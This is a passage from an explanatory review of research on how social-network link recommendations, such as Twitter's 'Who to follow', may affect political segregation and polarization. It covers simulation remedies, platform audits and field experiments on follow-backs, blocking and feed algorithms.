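The remedy that follows most directly from the 2021 paper is to suggest structurally distant people. Cinus and colleagues tested three versions of this, replacing some of PageRank's suggestions with random users, popular users or users who held different opinions. The last worked best, and replacing a small share of suggestions was enough to reverse the recommender's effect on both of their measures. They did not test whether people would accept the replacements, but they expect users to follow a celebrity more readily than a random stranger, and someone with opposing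 views might be even harder to accept.

Such changes do not always help, even in simulations. In the bachelor's thesis *Polarisation and Influence in Online Social Networks*, Mihăilă (2026) found that reordering link suggestions to favour diverse opinions or communities had a negligible effect on polarization under two opinion models.

Timing may also matter. Asikainen and colleagues advise intervening early because, in their model, a segregated network can stay segregated after people's preference for their own group weakens.

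### Adjusting the count of shared contacts

A less drastic approach keeps shared contacts but corrects for politics. Warton, Volny and Xu (2022), in *Counteracting Filter Bubbles with Homophily-Aware Link Recommendations*, tried it on a network of 22,405 Twitter users from the 2010 US midterm elections, whom earlier researchers had labelled left, right or neutral. They compared the ordinary count with three alternatives:

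- **Opposite side:** count shared contacts as usual, but suggest only people from the other side.
- **Ego score:** give more weight to shared contacts whose own circles are politically mixed.
- **Adjacent score:** favour pairs in which one person has a one-sided circle and the other a mixed one.

Each user then accepted the top suggestion. Modularity, which measures how far ties within the political groups exceed what is expected by chance, started at 0.417.

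| Method | Change in modularity | Shared contacts, relative to the best available candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary count | −0.008 | 100% |
| Opposite side | −0.173 | 83% |
| Ego score | −0.017 | 95% |
| Adjacent score | −0.082 | 91% |

Warton and colleagues prefer the adjacent score as a compromise. The ordinary count did not increase segregation in this simulation, but the simulation covered only a single round, in which nobody dropped a contact or changed their mind.

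The last column is their substitute for acceptance, and it is weak because it assumes that people judge a suggestion by the number of shared contacts. They might well refuse a political opponent with whom they share many. The opposite-side method also could not suggest anyone to about 3,000 users, who shared no contacts with anyone eligible. All three alternatives require the platform to know or guess its users' politics.

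### Choosing links by optimization

*Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks via Link Recommendation* (Zhu, Bao and Zhang, 2021) treats the problem as a search for the best set of new ties. It uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which each person has a fixed inner opinion and expresses an average of that opinion and the opinions their contacts express. The goal is to minimize a quantity that combines polarization and disagreement and is often called conflict.

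 It adds the squared distances of everyone's expressed opinion from the average to the squared differences between people who share a tie.

Adding a tie between two people lowers conflict by

(difference between their expressed opinions)² / (1 + r)

where r, a kind of network distance, lies between 0 and 2. The reduction can never be negative, so no new tie does harm in this model. It is largest for people who disagree strongly but are close in the network. Ana and Eva would be an excellent match, although linking them is how the closed circle began in the earlier example. The models differ because here nobody drops a contact to make room, and agreement never makes people more extreme.

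Zhu and colleagues' method repeatedly adds the tie that produces the largest reduction. On four small networks, it did almost as well as an exhaustive search. A faster version chose 50 ties for a YouTube network of 1.1 million users in under two hours. The networks were real, but the opinions were randomly generated, and the simulation added every chosen tie without modeling whether users would accept it.

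Wang and Kleinberg (2023) examined how reducing conflict affects relevance in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*. They removed 100 real ties at a time from Reddit and Twitter networks, mixed them with false ones and gave the list to 13 recommenders. A recommendation could take effect only if the tie was real. The method that only minimized conflict was the worst at finding real ties, and Wang and Kleinberg call it "barely usable" for relevance. Yet it usually reduced conflict the most, because the few real ties it found were very effective at doing so.

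Recommenders could sometimes make useful suggestions and also reduce conflict. In the easiest Reddit test, one neural-network recommender achieved up to 95% of the greatest possible reduction in conflict, while the Jaccard index mostly stayed below 20%. Recovering real ties is better evidence of usefulness than counting shared contacts, but people had already formed those ties, so it does not show how they would respond to an unfamiliar suggestion.

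Wang and Kleinberg also prove that conflict and unhappiness in the model always add up to the same total, however the network changes. They define unhappiness as people's disagreement with their contacts plus the gap between what they express and what they privately think. Within this model, the recommender that reduces conflict the most therefore makes its users least happy.

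## What studies of real platforms and users show

The 2021 argument applies to the real world only if link recommendations draw people into closed groups, those groups end up on different sides, and people's opinions move with those of their contacts. Researchers have tested these conditions separately, mostly on Twitter before it became X.

### Twitter before and after recommendations

Twitter launched its "Who to follow" suggestions on 30 July 2010 and extended them to all users within about a week. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after.

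Users formed 7.7 million new ties a day before the launch and 9.5 million after it. The share of new ties that closed a triangle rose from 72% to 75%. These figures imply that nearly nine in ten of the additional ties closed a triangle. The median new tie closed five triangles before the launch and seven after it.

So a real recommender did strengthen triadic closure. However, the most popular accounts gained most. Accounts with over 100,000 followers began gaining new ones about 50% faster, compared with about 20% for users overall. A celebrity can have followers in many different communities, so ties to celebrities may do little to make anyone's social circle more closed. Su and colleagues also used a network snapshot taken a year later, which left out any ties that users had dropped by then. They could see how recommendations added ties, but not whether those ties replaced older ones,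 as they do in the 2021 model.

### An audit of "Who to follow"

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, tested the recommender with 20 automated accounts during the 2022 US midterm elections. They created four accounts for each of five close Senate races. Two started by following the Democratic candidate and two by following the Republican.

One account in each pair then followed everyone that "Who to follow" suggested, usually four to six people twice a day. The other ignored the suggestions and twice a day followed six people chosen at random from those its contacts had recently retweeted. People who appeared more often were more likely to be chosen. Duskin and colleagues call this growth by social endorsement. The accounts grew for three to eight weeks, until they followed as many people as the median real follower of their candidate. The researchers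 also examined 928 of those real followers.

| Starting candidate | Source of new contacts | Density | Reciprocity | Contacts on the candidate's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Recommendations | 0.18 | 0.77 | 41% |
| Democrat | Retweets | 0.07 | 0.61 | 51% |
| Democrat | Real followers' own choices | – | – | 47% |
| Republican | Recommendations | 0.19 | 0.72 | 20% |
| Republican | Retweets | 0.13 | 0.61 | 79% |
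| Republican | Real followers' own choices | – | – | 43% |

The recommender led accounts into networks with higher density and reciprocity than retweets did. Density is the share of possible ties among an account's contacts that exist, and reciprocity is the share of those ties that run both ways. But the recommender's networks were less politically uniform than those built through retweets, especially for accounts that started with a Republican. Two of those accounts ended up following more left-leaning than right-leaning people.

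Both results are somewhat less clear than they look. The recommended accounts followed far more people than the retweeted accounts, with medians of 9,222 and 1,867 on the Democratic side. People who follow thousands of others are likely to be connected to one another whether or not they form a community, which may explain part of the density.

The political result depends on how Duskin and colleagues labelled people. They counted someone as left-leaning or right-leaning only if at least 80% of their election-related retweets favoured one side. They labelled everyone else neutral, including people who never retweeted anything political. Their index of cross-party ties matches the percentages in the table for five of the six groups if neutral contacts count as outsiders. On that count, a recommender that suggested neutral accounts, such as footballers, would look as diverse as one that suggested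 political opponents.

The audit supports the first half of the 2021 argument, that recommendations lead people into closely tied groups. The second half is that members of these groups come to agree as they influence one another. The groups in the audit did not share a political outlook, which complicates this claim, but Santos, Lelkes and Levin did not assume that members would agree at the start. The automated accounts had no opinions to change, and the researchers did not track whether the people those accounts followed grew more alike.

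Duskin and colleagues conclude that the recommender alone is not the key contributor to Twitter's political echo chambers. Their figures support this for a newcomer's first few weeks but provide little evidence about the long run. The real followers are also an imperfect baseline, since they could use "Who to follow" too. The samples were tiny, with five accounts for each combination of party and method, except for the group that started with Democrats and followed recommendations, which had four after Twitter suspended one. A few chance choices early on could also have shaped an account's whole network.

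Both studies are now out of date. Twitter has changed its algorithms and its user base since 2022, and it has restricted the data access that the audit relied on. More recent work has looked at the feed. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, who ran 120 automated accounts on X during the 2024 presidential election. Right-leaning accounts gained the most exposure to people who did not follow them. This audit examined whose posts X displays, not whom it suggests as a new contact.

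### How far ties follow politics

Closed groups can keep political camps apart only if people already connect along political lines or come to do so. To measure this, Quintana-Mathé, Guo and colleagues matched 1.1 million Twitter accounts to US voter records and examined who followed whom among them in 2020 (*Who Follows Whom?*, 2026).

Partisanship played a relatively minor role in who followed whom. A Democrat was about 2.5 times as likely to follow any given Democrat as any given Republican, the largest partisan gap in the study. African-American users were 3.5 times as likely to follow one another as to follow white users, and people in their twenties were 3.6 times as likely to follow one another as to follow people aged 50 to 64. Physical distance predicted ties better than party, race or age.

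Distance also explains some of the political sorting. Americans often live near people who vote as they do, so users who follow their neighbours end up following more people from their own party. This supports the 2021 argument, because a recommender that uses no political data can still pick up political divisions from the network. Two people in the same town may have several contacts in common and vote the same way, even if neither chose a contact for political reasons.

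The observed level of sorting is not enough to tell whether such a recommender would deepen the divisions. In a network with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, where everyone favours their own party by a factor of 2.5, about 71% of ties would stay within a party. By the arithmetic used earlier for friends of friends, a recommender that suggests people in proportion to their shared contacts would keep only 59% of new ties within a party, so the network would become more mixed. With the exponent η at 3, the figure would be about 75%, and the network would become slightly more divided.

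Users with only a weak preference for their own party can also end up following mostly its members. For 88% of Democrats, at least half of the matched users they followed were fellow Democrats, largely because Twitter had so many Democrats. Republicans followed slightly more Democrats than Republicans. Democrats who tweeted about the 2020 election favoured their own party more than other Democrats did, while among Republicans this was true only of those who posted more than 50 such tweets. The study covers individual voters, not news outlets, at a single point in time. Quintana-Mathé and colleagues note that it cannot separate the effects of algorithmic recommendations from those of triadic closure.

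### What people do with a new tie

The 2021 model assumes that users accept every suggestion. Several experiments have tested how real users respond when a stranger follows them. This is similar to receiving a suggestion, except that the stranger has already shown an interest.

In *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, researchers had automated accounts follow 842 Twitter users. These users were roughly three times as likely to follow back an account that supported their own party as one that supported the other.

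Users can also block a stranger, which prevents a tie from forming later. *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* (Martel, Mosleh and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with about 2,000 and 4,000 users. In the first, users were 12 times as likely to block an account from the opposing party as one from their own. In the second, they were about four times as likely to block an account from the opposing party as a politically neutral one. Blocking was still uncommon, and an account's being from the opposing party raised the chance of a block by six or seven percentage points.

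These effects look much stronger than the modest sorting in the voter records. One likely reason is that the automated accounts announced their party in their profiles and retweeted partisan sources, while many ordinary users give little sign of their politics. People may care a good deal about a stranger's party but seldom be able to tell what it is.

Mosleh, Eckles and Rand (2025), in *The invisible handshake*, isolated the effect of a shared contact on whether X users follow an account back. Their automated accounts first got some users to follow them back, then followed people who already followed one of those users, so that the shared contact appeared on the automated account's profile. Before following people in the control group, the researchers cut the tie to the shared contact by briefly blocking that contact. A single visible shared contact made people 35% more likely to follow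 back.

This is direct evidence that people are more willing to accept a new tie when they share contacts, which gives platforms a good reason to use shared contacts in their recommendations. The effect is much smaller than the threefold difference for shared partisanship, although the experiments differ too much for a strict comparison. This gap also suggests that political opponents with many shared contacts would be harder to recommend than Warton, Volny and Xu's simulation implies. Triadic closure and homophily probably operate at the same time on a real platform.

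### Contact with opponents

Whether connecting people who have few contacts in common moderates their opinions depends on how many move toward their opponents' views and how many move further away. Field experiments have found evidence of both responses.

Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, paid Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that retweeted politicians, commentators and organisations from the opposing political side. Republicans became substantially more conservative. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

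Ro'ee Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. People who saw news from the opposing side became less hostile to the other party, but their political opinions did not detectably change.

Bail and colleagues found that opinions hardened, while Levy found that feelings towards opponents softened. One person could experience both, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Only the first outcome has a counterpart in the 2021 model, which has no variable for dislike. Both experiments also exposed people to professional political content. A friend of a friend who mentions the car ban once a month among personal posts might have a very different effect from a daily stream of posts by opposing politicians.

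### Feeds, videos and slow effects

Most of the wider evidence on recommenders and polarization concerns content recommendation, which selects the posts, articles or videos people see. It is only indirectly relevant to link recommendation, which also affects what people see because their contacts supply much of their feed.

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, compared how contacts and the feed algorithm affect what users see, using 18 of the automated accounts from the 2022 audit. They scored the people whose tweets appeared in each feed from −1 (left-leaning) to +1 (right-leaning). Switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed moved the average 0.12 to the right. Having a mostly right-leaning set of contacts instead of a left-leaning one moved it by 1.54. A system that changes whom people follow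 could therefore affect what they see more than one that reorders the posts in their feeds.

Seeing different content does not necessarily change people's opinions. In *Consensus or conflict?*, Sadiq and Shukla (2026) reviewed 60 studies of recommenders published between 2020 and 2025. They found more extensive and direct evidence that recommenders shape what people see than that they polarize opinions. Only 14 of the studies directly traced a feedback loop, in which people's responses alter what the system recommends next, and some of those traced it only in a computer model. Sadiq and Shukla include the 2024 audit among the 14, but the loop in that audit was between accounts' ties and the suggestions they received, and did not include changes of opinion.

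The largest experiments on video recommendations found that they had little effect on viewers' opinions. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 8,883 participants on a site that resembled YouTube. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four options, either two from each side or three from the side just watched and one from the other.

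The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but hardly changed their attitudes. Conservatives, for instance, chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often than with balanced recommendations. The only detectable effects on policy opinions were in the third study, where conservatives shifted by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video shifted by 0.05. In the fourth study, sequences of increasingly extreme videos had no more effect than sequences that stayed at the same level.

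Liu and colleagues stress that sessions averaging 23 minutes cannot rule out effects that build up over months or years. The 2021 mechanism works in this gradual way. In the version of the model described earlier, a person at +2 whose contacts all agree moves to about 2.03 in one time step, and almost to the maximum after enough steps. The first move is less than 0.2% of the range from −10 to +10, while the YouTube experiments could reliably detect only shifts of 2% to 4% of their scale. Nobody knows how much real time one step represents, so the lack of a short-term effect neither refutes nor supports the model.

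Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed adopted more conservative positions on policy and began to follow more conservative activists. Users who switched away from it changed little and kept following the activists they had found through it. Neither switch had a detectable effect on hostility between parties.

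A feed algorithm can thus change users' ties as well as the posts they see, and the new ties can outlast the algorithm. This is a problem for any experiment that turns a recommender off for a few weeks and looks for an improvement, because users keep the network it has already helped build.

Experiments that randomly assign individuals also miss the effects a recommender has on people through their contacts. When Ben accepts a suggestion, he changes how many contacts Carla and Dan share, and therefore which suggestions they receive. If Ben is in the treatment group and Carla is in the control group, the recommender's effect on Ben spills over to her, so comparing the two understates the recommender's effect on the whole circle.
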